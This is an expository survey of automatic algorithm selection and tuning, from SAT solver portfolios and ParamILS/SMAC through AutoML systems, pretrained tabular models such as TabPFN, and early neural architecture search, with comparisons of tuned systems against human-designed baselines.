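Selectors have always gained least on industrial problems. The solvers for these problems are mostly relatives of MiniSat and tend to succeed and fail on the same instances. Computing features also takes longer, averaging 158 seconds per application instance in 2011, compared with 31 seconds per random instance. On one industrial set in the 2015 challenge, the best entry closed only 13% of the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. On another in 2017, the best entry closed 35%, even though the virtual best solver was 13 times faster than the single best.

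However, the potential gain did not shrink between 2009 and 2014. The Shapley values that Fréchette and colleagues report add up to the virtual best score, so we can calculate from them how many application instances a perfect selector would have solved.

| Year | Single best solver | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 204 | 229 |
| 2011 | 215 | 254 |
| 2013 | 231 | 283 |
| 2014 | 231 | 276 |

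The virtual best solved 12% more instances than the single best in 2009 and 19% more in 2014. Part of the increase comes from the growth in entrants from 16 to 32, because adding a solver can raise the virtual best but never lower it. Still, selection could have helped even as single solvers improved, but the selectors couldn't predict well enough which solver to use.

It is less clear what has happened since. The dominance of Kissat versions in 2025 suggests there is less variety to exploit, but solvers with similar totals may still solve different instances. Modern solvers also switch between search modes while they run, which gives a single program some of the benefit that once required a portfolio. A smaller gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver would therefore not necessarily mean that combining methods has become less useful.

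## Tuning solvers automatically, 1993 to 2020

Tuning changes a program by making the choices that its author left open, whereas a selector can only run programs that people have finished. Developers had always tuned by hand, so the early work on automatic tuning offers a fairly direct comparison of people and machines.

### Early contests with human programmers

In *Integrating Heuristics for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Minton (1993) tested Multi-TAC, a system that writes programs for problems in which variables must satisfy a set of conditions. People supplied a library of general algorithms and heuristics. Multi-TAC adapted the heuristics to the problem, searched for the best combination and assembled it into a complete program.

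Multi-TAC was tested on the problem of choosing as few edges of a graph as possible so that no two of them touch and no other edge could be added without touching one of them. If the edges AB, BC and CD join four points in a row, then AB and CD together are a valid choice, but BC alone is better because it uses fewer edges. Multi-TAC's programs performed about as well as hand-coded ones, partly because it chose heuristics to suit the kind of instances being solved. However, the test covered only one specialised problem, on which programmers had probably spent little effort.

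In the late 1990s, two numerical libraries used automatic tuning to compete with a stronger baseline, the routines that hardware makers had written by hand for their own processors. ATLAS, by Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra, multiplies matrices. During installation, it times many versions of the central loop and keeps the fastest. FFTW, by Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson, computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. It times different ways of breaking a large transform into smaller ones. Both libraries were competitive with the manufacturers' code on many machines. They were also easier to move to a new processor, because moving them required only another automatic search.

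ATLAS and FFTW could easily evaluate each version of their code. Multiplying two matrices of a given size takes about the same time whatever numbers they contain, so a short test is nearly enough to measure a version's speed. A SAT solver's running time can differ enormously between two formulas of the same size, so a tuning program has to test each setting on many formulas.

### The configuration problem

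A tuner looks for the setting with the lowest total cost, such as running time, over a set of instances. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) uses the average instead, which leads to the same setting. It also allows for parameters that matter only if another parameter has a certain value, and for combinations that developers forbid because they don't work. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) adds that the training instances only stand in for the future ones that the user cares about.

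Fully testing a single setting on 500 instances, with a limit of 300 seconds each, takes 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours, if the setting solves none of them. A tuner therefore needs to reject bad settings quickly and choose promising ones to try next.

### Racing, ParamILS and SMAC

Racing tests many settings together and drops the weaker ones along the way. F-Race, which Mauro Birattari and colleagues introduced in 2002, runs all its candidates on one instance after another, ranks them, and uses a statistical test to remove those that are clearly worse. If it starts with 100 settings and drops about half of those left after every 10 instances, it reaches a single setting after about 2,000 runs, whereas running all 100 settings on 500 instances would take 50,000. A later program, irace, samples new settings close to the winners and repeats the process.

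Racing in this form reduces the number of runs but not their length, and a bad setting can use up the whole time limit on every instance. Hutter and colleagues left irace out of their competition because its developers advised against using it to minimise running time.

ParamILS, from 2007, automates what many developers do by hand. It changes one parameter at a time, keeps the change if the solver gets faster, and continues until no single change helps. Even then, changing two parameters together might help. In the SAT solver Glucose, for example, two parameters jointly control how often the search restarts, and Schede and colleagues warn that the two can work against each other. ParamILS therefore changes several parameters at random, repeats the one-at-a-time search from there, and keeps the better of the old and new settings.

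The most widely used version of ParamILS tests each new setting on only one instance at first and adds runs if the setting does well. It also stops a run early once the new setting can no longer beat the best one so far. For example, if the best setting solved five instances in a total of 50 seconds and a new setting has already used 50 seconds on the first two, ParamILS stops it. Stopping runs early can speed up tuning by orders of magnitude when the best setting is much faster than the time limit.

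SMAC, from 2011, uses the earlier runs to predict how settings it has not tried would perform. Its model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the restart interval is above 100. Besides the parameter values, the model can use instance features like those in SATzilla. SMAC repeats three steps:

1. It fits the model to all the runs so far.
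2. It picks a setting that the model predicts will be fast, or one from a part of the search space where it has little data.
3. It runs that setting on one or more instances and compares it with the best setting so far.

SMAC can work directly with numerical parameters, while ParamILS needs a short list of values for each one. Researchers have also used these methods to tune machine learning models and configuration programs themselves.

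### Spear against its developer

By 2007, Domagoj Babić had written a SAT solver called Spear, mainly for checking software, and had spent a week making it faster by hand. Hutter, Babić and colleagues report in *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* that he spent the week improving the code and tuning about twenty search parameters. He tuned the parameters on a small set of fairly easy instances to get quick feedback. The results were erratic. On one instance, a tiny difference in how two number formats round determined whether the solver finished in 0.34 seconds or failed to finish in 6,000.

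The group first ran a blind test, which Babić and Frank Hutter also describe in *SPEAR Theorem Prover*. Babić gave Hutter the program and a rough range for each parameter but kept the default values secret. One three-day run of ParamILS on 300 mixed instances produced a setting that was 21% faster on new ones, measured by the geometric mean, which counts each instance's speedup equally. The new setting had its largest advantage on hard instances, although Babić had feared that tuning with a limit of 10 seconds per run would produce a setting that failed on them.

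They then tuned Spear separately for two uses. Each tuning used ten parallel runs, which lasted two days for IBM's hardware-verification problems and three days for software verification. The table gives the average seconds per solved instance on the test sets, with the number of solved instances in brackets. MiniSAT, a leading solver at the time, ran with its default settings.

| Solver | Hardware (377 instances) | Software (302 instances) |
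|---|---|---|
| Spear, hand-tuned default | 341 (287) | 787 (298) |
| Spear, tuned on mixed instances | 223 (287) | 36 (302) |
| Spear, tuned for this use | 114 (291) | 1.5 (302) |
| MiniSAT | 361 (289) | 161 (302) |

Tuning Spear for each use made it 4.5 times faster on hardware problems and over 500 times faster on software problems, measured on the instances that the default settings could solve. According to the University of British Columbia, Spear tuned with ParamILS also won a category of the 2007 competition for satisfiability modulo theories, an extension of SAT.

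The 500-fold speedup was due as much to Spear's slow default as to ParamILS. Babić had tuned the default on easy instances, and it was much slower than MiniSAT on hard software instances. The tuned Spear was about 100 times faster than MiniSAT on software and 3 times faster on hardware. These are large gains, but MiniSAT's default had to work on all kinds of problems. Nobody tested how much Babić could have improved Spear with another week of tuning on the software instances alone.

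### Commercial solvers and solver frameworks

CPLEX was a harder test, because its makers had put years of work into the default settings. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers*, let ParamILS change 76 CPLEX parameters, which allowed 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. For each of seven sets of problems, they ran ParamILS ten times in parallel, for two days each.

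With settings tuned by ParamILS, CPLEX ran 2 to 52 times faster on new instances than with its default settings. The largest gain was on a model for planning a wildlife corridor for grizzly bears, where the average time fell from 851 to 16 seconds. Gurobi, which had fewer parameters to change, became only 1.2 to 2.3 times faster. CPLEX came with its own tuning tool, which tries a few settings that its developers picked by hand. ParamILS beat this tool on six of the seven sets of instances with the same amount of computing, and on three of the sets the tool returned the default.

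Tuning sped up the open-source solver lpsolve the most, by a factor of 153 on a set of auction problems. Tuned lpsolve still took 124 seconds on average, while untuned CPLEX took 60, so tuning did not make up for the human work that had gone into CPLEX.

Tuning can also assemble a solver from parts. SATenstein is a framework of components for local search, in which a solver starts with values for all the variables and changes them one at a time. Hutter and colleagues report that automatic configuration turned SATenstein into state-of-the-art solvers for new types of instances. They also mention FastDownward-SMAC, which combined SMAC and a planning system with many parameters, and won the learning track for non-portfolio entries at the 2014 planning competition.

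Alex Fukunaga's CLASS, from 2002, went further toward inventing heuristics. Fukunaga saw that several well-known rules for choosing which variable to change were combinations of the same building blocks. CLASS used genetic programming to breed new combinations, and its rules were competitive with the best human-designed ones for the same kind of solver. But the building blocks came from Fukunaga's analysis of the human designs.

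### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues organised a challenge in 2013 and 2014 that gave every solver the same automatic tuning. Developers submitted their solvers with a list of parameters. The organisers then tuned each solver separately for each family of instances. They used several tuning methods, giving each one two days on five cores in 2013 and on four in 2014. They kept the setting that did best on the training instances and ran only that one on the test instances, with a limit of five minutes per instance. The solvers had from 2 to 241 parameters in 2013, and up to 323 in 2014. The tuning took about 6 years of processor time in 2013 and 8 in 2014.

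The table shows how many test instances stayed unsolved, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the results for each family, assuming that a user runs the best untuned solver for each one.

| Track | Winner | Winner's default | Winner tuned | Best single untuned solver | Best untuned solver per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial 2013 | Lingeling | 136 | 115 | 122 | 117 |
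| Crafted 2013 | Clasp | 139 | 96 | 135 | 130 |
| Random 2013 | Clasp | 261 | 250 | 254 | 12 |
| Industrial 2014 | Lingeling | 119 | 107 | 113 | 107 |
| Crafted 2014 | Clasp | 211 | 102 | 115 | 98 |
| Random 2014 | Clasp | 18 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Random satisfiable 2014 | ProbSAT | 284 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Tuning changed the rankings greatly, and none of the seven winners would have come first with its default settings. With its defaults, Clasp would have been sixth in the 2013 random track and fifth in the 2014 crafted track. Ordinary competitions run solvers only with default settings, so their rankings can be a poor guide for users who can tune.

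However, tuning usually gave only a small gain in solved instances over picking the best untuned solver for each family. Tuning was clearly better only in the 2013 crafted track. It was far worse in the 2013 random track, because Clasp could not solve any instance of one family that an untuned local-search solver handled easily. In the other five tracks, the two approaches differed by at most four solved instances. This comparison somewhat favors the untuned solvers, because it picks them by their test results. The two approaches also work well together. Picking the best tuned solver for each family would have left 101 instances unsolved in the 2014 industrial track and 93 in the crafted track.

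Tuning also saved time on instances that the default configuration could already solve, a benefit that counting unsolved instances does not measure. For example, tuning made Lingeling 20 times faster on a set of easy software-verification problems.

The largest single speedup was 1,500-fold, for ProbSAT on a family of random formulas. ProbSAT solved none of the 250 test instances with its default settings, but after tuning it solved them all in under 2 seconds on average. The competition counted each failure as 3,000 seconds, and counting it as the actual limit of 300 seconds would reduce the speedup to about 150-fold. Two other solvers in the track could already solve the whole family with their default settings.

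Solvers with many parameters often gained a lot from tuning, but the gains didn't consistently rise with the number of parameters. DCCASat+march-rw had a single parameter and became at least four times faster on all three of its families, while CSCCSat2014, which had only a few, didn't improve at all. The choice of tuning method mattered less. Using SMAC alone would have given similar results to using all the methods together, with a fraction of the computing.

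### Where further tuning brought less

Tuning helps little when a solver's default settings are already good. Hutter and colleagues tried 100 random settings of Clasp on two families from the 2014 challenge. On N-Rooks, a set of chessboard puzzles, about 20% of the random settings beat the default, and tuning cut the number of unsolved test instances from 81 to 0. On LABS, a family based on designing binary sequences, none of the random settings beat the default, and tuning raised the number of unsolved instances from 87 to 93.

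Long running times made LABS even harder to tune. In the same two days, the tuners could run Clasp about 14,400 times on N-Rooks but only 1,800 times on LABS. A tuner gets no useful information when every run fails to solve its instance within the time limit. ParamILS did not improve lpsolve on two of its six problem sets because none of the thousands of runs it tried solved an instance within 300 seconds.

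Some instances remained unsolved with every setting the tuners found. On IBM's hardware problems, Lingeling failed on 69 of 302 test instances in both years of the challenge, with or without tuning. Other strong solvers failed on about as many. When the organisers later raised the time limit from 300 to 5,000 seconds, the best tuned solver still left 64 unsolved. Progress on such instances probably requires new solving techniques.

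Mixed instance sets limit the gain from tuning because one setting has to suit every instance. General tuning had already made Spear much faster on software verification, and tuning it only for software verification made it another 24 times faster. For mixed sets, Eggensperger and colleagues recommend selectors or methods that choose a setting for each instance.

Over-tuning was another limit. After the challenge, the organisers tuned Clasp on LABS for much longer, in 32 runs of 10 days each. The number of unsolved training instances fell from 86 to 83, but the number of unsolved test instances rose from 87 to 88. Across random settings, training and test scores agreed closely on both LABS and N-Rooks. But among the best 20% of settings, the correlation between them was 0.98 on N-Rooks and only 0.49 on LABS. So a few training instances may be enough to reject bad settings, but telling good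 ones apart can take many more.

CPLEX showed the same problem on a set of shift-scheduling problems with only 50 training instances, where longer tuning made it faster on the training instances but slower on the test instances. Hutter and colleagues concluded from experience that about 1,000 instances are usually enough, which is more than many users have. A tuner can even over-tune to the random numbers a solver uses. Eggensperger and colleagues used SMAC to tune a local-search solver on a single instance with a single random seed. The tuned solver did very well with that seed but poorly on the same instance with other seeds.

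The gains from longer tuning vary a lot. The CPLEX study gives the average solving time on new instances after different amounts of tuning:

| Problem set | Default | 2 processor-days of tuning | 20 processor-days of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 59.8 s | 14.2 s | 11.9 s |
| Wildlife corridor | 851 s | 161 s | 18 s |

On the auction problems, the first two days of tuning made CPLEX about four times faster, and ten times as much tuning sped it up by only another factor of 1.2. On the wildlife problems, the extra tuning sped it up by another factor of almost nine. Such differences are hard to predict. Eggensperger and colleagues observe that tuning often finds a sudden improvement after long periods without any, so a long stretch without improvement is weak evidence that the search has finished.

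Theory gives some guidance on how long to tune. ParamILS would find the best setting for its training instances if it could run forever, but that guarantee has little practical use. In 2017, Robert Kleinberg, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Brendan Lucier proved a stronger result for their method, Structured Procrastination. With high probability, it finds a setting whose average running time is close to the best candidate's, provided a small share of the longest runs is cut off. In the worst case, it does this nearly as fast as any method could.

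When the search space is too large to try every setting, guarantees of this kind apply only to a random sample of settings. A random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one of the best 1%. But CPLEX has 10⁴⁷ possible settings, so the best 1% contains 10⁴⁵, and the fastest of these could be far faster than most of the others.

### Programming by optimization

In *Beyond programming*, Hoos argues that experts are poorly suited to choosing among many interacting options, because this requires searching a huge space, which computers do better. Hoos and Hutter (2016), in *Programming by Optimization*, therefore advise software developers not to commit to design choices too early, but to devise alternatives, keep them in the program, and let an automatic search pick the best combination for each use.

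Early versions of Spear, for example, exposed only a few parameters. The results of tuning encouraged Babić to expose every fixed value in the code and add new options, for a total of 26 parameters. Babić had also considered removing an unfinished feature that simplifies formulas by eliminating variables and clauses, because it didn't reliably help, but it did once ParamILS found good settings for it. Researchers may well discard other good ideas because they test them with poor settings, and automatic tuning that uses few resources could prevent some of these mistakes.

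Other developers also added parameters. Between the 2013 and 2014 challenges, Lingeling went from 241 parameters to 323, and Riss from 125 to 214. But people have to write and maintain all these options, and rare combinations can contain bugs. When Hutter and colleagues tuned Gurobi and lpsolve, some combinations crashed the solvers or produced wrong answers. Before the main experiments, they excluded the faulty combinations they had found, and they counted any later failure as infinitely slow so that ParamILS would avoid it.

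This division of labour also limits how far the gains can build on each other. A setting that is excellent for one family of instances often doesn't help with another, so the next user has to start again. The set of options grows over time, but people write the new ones.

Automatic tuning also spread slowly. Swan, Adriaensen and colleagues found in *Metaheuristics "In the Large"* (2020) that automated algorithm design was still largely confined to experts and isolated case studies, despite decades of research.

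## Automating the choice of machine learning models, 2012 to 2026

Machine learning methods also have settings that someone must choose in advance, such as how many tests a decision tree may apply to each row of a table. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the values a method learns from data. The University of British Columbia group that had tuned Spear and CPLEX already used machine learning inside its tuning programs. In *A Decade of AutoML*, Hutter (2023) recalls that it seemed obvious to use those programs to tune machine learning methods.

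### Choosing a method and its settings together

WEKA is a free software package that was popular with beginners, who had to choose among its 39 classification methods. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) ran all 39 with default settings on 21 datasets. On one dataset, the methods' error rates ranged from 5% to 99%. Every method did at least 22% worse than the best one on at least one dataset.

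The group defined the task as choosing the method and its settings together:

(A*, λ*) = the method A and settings λ that minimise (1/k) × the sum of L(A, λ, i) over i = 1, …, k.

This uses cross-validation, which splits the training data into k parts, here ten. L(A, λ, i) is the share of wrong predictions on part i after the method has trained on the other parts. The group treated the choice of method as one more parameter, whose value determines which of the others matter. Solver tuners such as SMAC could already handle such parameters, so they could search the whole space. The space had 786 parameters, and even allowing each at most ten values would give over 10⁴⁷ combinations.

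The resulting program, Auto-WEKA, ran for 120 processor-hours per dataset. The main comparison was with a random search over methods and settings that ran for an average of 400 processor-hours. The SMAC version of Auto-WEKA had lower cross-validation error than the random search on 20 of the 21 datasets. On test data, its error was lower on 15 datasets, equal on 3 and higher on 3.

The losses came on small datasets. On a set of 700 German credit records, SMAC cut the cross-validation error from 22.5% to 19.6%, but the test error rose from 27.3% to 28.3%. On 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, the test error fell from 64.5% to 55.9%, but the chosen model still misclassified more than half the photographs. Auto-WEKA could only choose from the models in WEKA, which had no neural networks designed for images.

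### Random search and Bayesian optimization

Random search is more effective than it sounds. Suppose a model has two settings and only one of them matters. A grid search with three values for each setting takes nine training runs but tests only three values of the important one, while random search can test nine values of it in the same number of runs.

Bayesian optimization is the family of methods to which SMAC belongs. Besides predicting the error of each untested setting, it estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement,

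EI(λ) = the expected value of max(c_min − c(λ), 0),

where c_min is the lowest error so far and c(λ) is the unknown error of setting λ. Say the lowest error so far is 20%. One untested setting will almost certainly give 19%, so its expected improvement is 1 point. Another is equally likely to give 12% or 30%. Its average is worse, at 21%, but its expected improvement is half of 8 points, or 4. The method tries the second setting, because a bad result costs only one training run.

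### Successive halving

Each of those training runs can take hours. Successive halving saves time by trying many settings briefly and training only the ones that do well for longer. In this example, 16 settings start with one minute of training each. After every round, the better half continues to the next round, where each setting gets twice as much time.

| Round | Settings left | Minutes each | Minutes in total |
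|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The whole search takes 80 minutes, even if every round restarts training from scratch. Training all 16 settings for 16 minutes each would take 256 minutes, and a random search could fully train only five settings in 80 minutes.

A setting that learns slowly but ends up best can be dropped in the first round. To guard against this, Hyperband repeats the procedure, starting some runs with many settings and very short trials and others with a few settings and long trials.

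Training on less data can also shorten a trial. In Hutter's example, a model for recognising handwritten digits takes several hours to train on 50,000 images and a few seconds on 390. The search ran up to 1,000 times faster when most of it used such small samples.

Hyperband and Bayesian optimization help most at different stages of a search. Hutter reports a test on one dataset in which Hyperband was 20 times faster than random search early on, but only 3 times faster by the end. Bayesian optimization was no faster than random search at first and 10 times faster later. BOHB, which combines the two methods, was 20 times faster early and 50 times faster late.

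### Warm starts and ensembles

People who tuned a solver for a new use usually had to start the search from scratch. Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids some of this work by measuring simple features of a new dataset, such as the number of rows, and starting with settings that worked well on similar datasets. According to Hutter, this made the search about 100 times faster, so that an hour on one processor was enough. This is one of the few recorded cases in which the results of earlier automated searches made later ones much faster, though it only works if the new dataset resembles the old ones.

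Auto-sklearn also combines the good models it finds during its search into an ensemble. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Real models tend to fail on the same rows, so the gain is smaller, but the ensemble takes little extra compute because the search has already trained the models.

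### The ChaLearn challenges

The first ChaLearn AutoML challenge, in 2015 and 2016, tested these ideas in public. It had an automatic track and a "tweakathon", each with five phases. In the automatic track, programs ran on datasets that the programs' developers had not seen, usually with a limit of 20 minutes. In the tweakathon, up to 130 teams could adjust their models by hand on their own computers.

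*Thank You, and Farewell* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Freiburg team behind auto-sklearn finished in the top three in nine of the ten phases and won six. The team won both tracks in each of the last two rounds.

This is good evidence, but it isn't quite a comparison of a machine with people. The Freiburg team could also adjust its own tweakathon entries, and it spent the 14 months of the challenge improving auto-sklearn. In the tweakathon, therefore, developers using their own strong tool beat other teams using whatever tools they had. Nobody could intervene in the automatic track, but the opponents were also programs.

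In the second challenge, held in 2017 and 2018, a successor to auto-sklearn finished ahead of 41 other systems. It combined successive halving with a fixed portfolio of starting settings. All the entrants were automatic, so the result doesn't show how people would have done.

### Benchmarks for tabular data

Most AutoML systems work on tables, such as patient records or bank transactions. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for such systems, includes a tuned random forest meant to mimic a person's typical first approach. The benchmark tunes only one of the forest's settings, trying up to 11 values. A system that beats this forest improves on a quick first attempt, which is much easier than matching an expert's best work.

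Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a more demanding benchmark of 51 datasets. It tunes each ordinary model with 200 random settings and can combine the results in an ensemble. The ranking uses Elo scores, as in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points by definition, and a model that is d points ahead of another should beat it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

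which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

For two decades the strongest models for tabular data were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the 2025 results, the boosted-tree program CatBoost came first when each model used only its best setting. When each model could combine several of its settings in an ensemble, two neural networks and LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, overtook CatBoost. A simulated ensemble of all the models beat every single model and AutoGluon, an AutoML system from Amazon. Combining different solvers had similarly beaten the best single solver.

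### Pretrained models that replace the search

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in 2023, avoids most of the search. Suppose a table lists 500 patients with known outcomes and 10 with unknown outcomes. An AutoML system would train many models on the 500 and choose among them. TabPFN takes all 510 rows as input and predicts the 10 missing outcomes in a single pass, without training on this table. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it learned from a huge number of other tables how outcomes tend to depend on the remaining columns.

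Those other tables are mostly artificial. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, describe how they generate them for a later model of this kind:

1. The generator draws a random graph of causes and effects.
2. It assigns a random function to each link and sends random values through the graph.
3. It picks some of the results as columns and one as the target to predict.
4. It adds flaws that real tables have, such as noise and missing values.
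5. It discards the table if a small ensemble of trees can't predict the target at all.

The training schedule of their largest model comes to about 138 million such tables and 11,600 hours on graphics processors. The developers train the model once, and every user afterwards gets predictions without a search. The model's software still uses some of the older tricks, such as averaging 16 predictions made with differently prepared versions of the table.

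Human effort has moved to the design of the generator and the network. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed both in an open model called TabICLv2. Their final model gained 336 Elo points on TabArena's regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number instead of a category. Improving the generator alone gained 228 points.

The first TabPFN could handle at most 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 10,000 rows for the second version, 100,000 for version 2.5 in late 2025, and a million for version 3 in 2026.

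Several of the people who built the solver tuners also worked on TabPFN, and Hutter co-founded Prior Labs, the company that now develops it. In August 2026 Hutter, Marius Lindauer, Katharina Eggensperger and Matthias Feurer closed automl.org, the website of their research groups, because the groups had moved apart and a shared site no longer described them. They said explicitly that the closure did not mean the end of the field, which by then had its own conference and textbooks.

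### The standings in 2025 and 2026

The two approaches were still roughly even in November 2025. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the tuned model beat AutoGluon 1.4 run for four hours on regression and came close to it on classification. By September 2026 the pretrained models no longer needed tuning to win. The table gives some of the TabArena results that Jäger and colleagues report. "Possible gain" is how much a user could still improve by switching to the best model for each dataset, so lower is better.

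| Method | Elo | Possible gain | Training seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% | 1.8 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, 4-hour limit, non-commercial | 1,786 | 8.2% | 14.5 |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned ensemble | 1,474 | 14.3% | 2,951 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,404 | 16.4% | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1,394 | 16.1% | 1,346 |
| CatBoost, default | 1,355 | 16.9% | 5.9 |
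| LightGBM, default | 1,178 | 20.6% | 2.0 |

AutoGluon leads the tuned boosted trees by about 380 Elo points, so it should win 90% of the comparisons. Tuning helps less when the defaults are better, as it did for solvers. A tuned LightGBM ensemble should beat default LightGBM 79% of the time, but for CatBoost, which has much better defaults, the figure is only 56%, even after more than 200 times as much training. TabPFN-3.5 appears to need very little time here partly because the times leave out its pretraining.

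The lead has since changed hands. In the standings that Cheng and colleagues published at the end of October 2026, Kumo Tabular had 1,957 points and LimiX-2, another pretrained model, had 1,948. A 9-point gap corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons, and the uncertainty on each score is around 100 points, so the standings don't establish which of the two is better. Both are clearly ahead of the best boosted trees, which scored about 1,410.

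Progress within the new approach has been fast. In the same standings, the version of TabPFN-2.5 that was also trained on real tables has 1,499 points with default settings. Kumo Tabular, released about a year later, should beat it 93% of the time. Its possible gain is 4.4%, down from 13.9%. For a long time, more tuning of boosted trees brought little improvement, and a different kind of model ended that period.

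Most of these scores come from the models' developers, whose own model ranks first in nearly every new report. Cheng and colleagues are an exception because their model came 11th, and their table supports Kumo Tabular's lead. Erickson and colleagues disclose that several of them helped develop AutoGluon, TabPFN or other models on the list.

A more serious limitation is that TabArena contains only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. A hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients, or a shop may want to predict next month from last year's data. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes such cases. Jäger and colleagues found that tuned ensembles of neural networks still outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on grouped data, time-ordered data and large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the ensembles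 on grouped and time-ordered data. Kumo Tabular leads BeyondArena overall, but its advantage over the best tuned ensemble is about 200 points on classification and about 220 on regression, compared with roughly 480 on TabArena.

### What data scientists still do

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications*, expected programs to take over constructing useful data columns, choosing the model and tuning it. They left defining the problem, collecting the data and deploying the finished model to people.

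Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, most of them AutoML researchers, found in *Position* (2024) that the situation was still roughly the same. They divide a machine learning project into six phases: understanding the business and its data, preparing the data, building the model, evaluating it, deploying it, and monitoring it. AutoML had concentrated on making the model in the third phase more accurate. Many systems were designed to run without further input once started, although users often discover what they need only after seeing a first result. In one user study they cite, participants went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high, because they couldn't see how the automatic tools had reached their results.

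They also complained that the systems often couldn't handle data spread over several tables or data ordered in time. Pretrained models have since made progress on both, and language-model agents have begun to attempt other parts of the job.

Preparing data is harder to automate than it looks. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will stop paying, and its table has a column for the date of the first letter from a debt collector. A model that uses this column will score almost perfectly in tests but be useless for new borrowers, who haven't had any letters yet. No search over models and settings will reveal the mistake, because using the column raises the test score, so someone has to know what the column means.

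TabArena examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The others were duplicates, had the wrong size or licence, had quality problems, didn't represent a real prediction task, or needed a different kind of split. Programs could filter out duplicates and datasets of the wrong size, but people had to check the other criteria one dataset at a time.

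## Searching for neural network architectures, 2016 to 2023

AutoML systems mostly choose among models that people have designed. In neural architecture search, a program designs part of the model by choosing which operations a neural network performs and how they connect. Image networks consist mostly of convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. Researchers developed most search methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, then tested the resulting designs on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

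### The first search with reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes a network through a series of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. The new network trains on 45,000 images, and its accuracy on another 5,000 determines the reward R. The controller's parameters θ then move in the direction

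(R − b) × the gradient of log P(choices; θ),

where P is the probability that the controller gave to these choices and b is a running average of earlier rewards. A network with an above-average reward makes its choices more likely in future, and one with a below-average reward makes them less likely.

The controller tried 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search lasted three to four weeks, so it took roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The controller's own network misclassified 4.47% of the test images, and Zoph and Le lowered this to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. DenseNet, which people designed, had an error of 3.74% in one version and 3.46% in a newer one.

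They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word of a text in turn. On Penn Treebank, a standard language benchmark, a network using their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. A perplexity of 62 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 62 equally likely words.

That lead disappeared within about a year. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists newer results for the LSTM, a recurrent cell that people designed in 1997. A search over its settings brought it to 59.5, better regularisation to 57.3, and a new output layer to 56.0. All three networks had less than half the parameters of the network with the searched cell.

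### Searching for a cell instead of a network

Running such a search directly on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for two small building blocks, called cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves it (*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, 2017). People decided how to stack the cells and how many to use, and picked the 13 operations that a cell could contain, based on what was common in existing networks. The controller made the remaining 50 choices. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

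On ImageNet, the resulting network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published human design. SENet, a human design that was still unpublished, was equally accurate but needed almost twice as much computation per image. Among networks small enough for a phone, NASNet-A reached 74.0%, while ShuffleNet, a human design, reached 70.9%. A year later, another group's comparison listed a ShuffleNet of about the same size at 73.7%, which reduced NASNet-A's lead to 0.3 points.

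Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same kind of cells with a simpler method. It starts with 100 random designs and repeats four steps:

1. It draws 25 networks at random from the population.
2. It copies the most accurate of them and changes one connection or one operation.
3. It trains the new network and adds it to the population.
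4. It removes the oldest network, even if that network is good.

Removing the oldest network helps because training is noisy. A network that scored well by luck soon disappears, and its design survives only if copies of it also score well.

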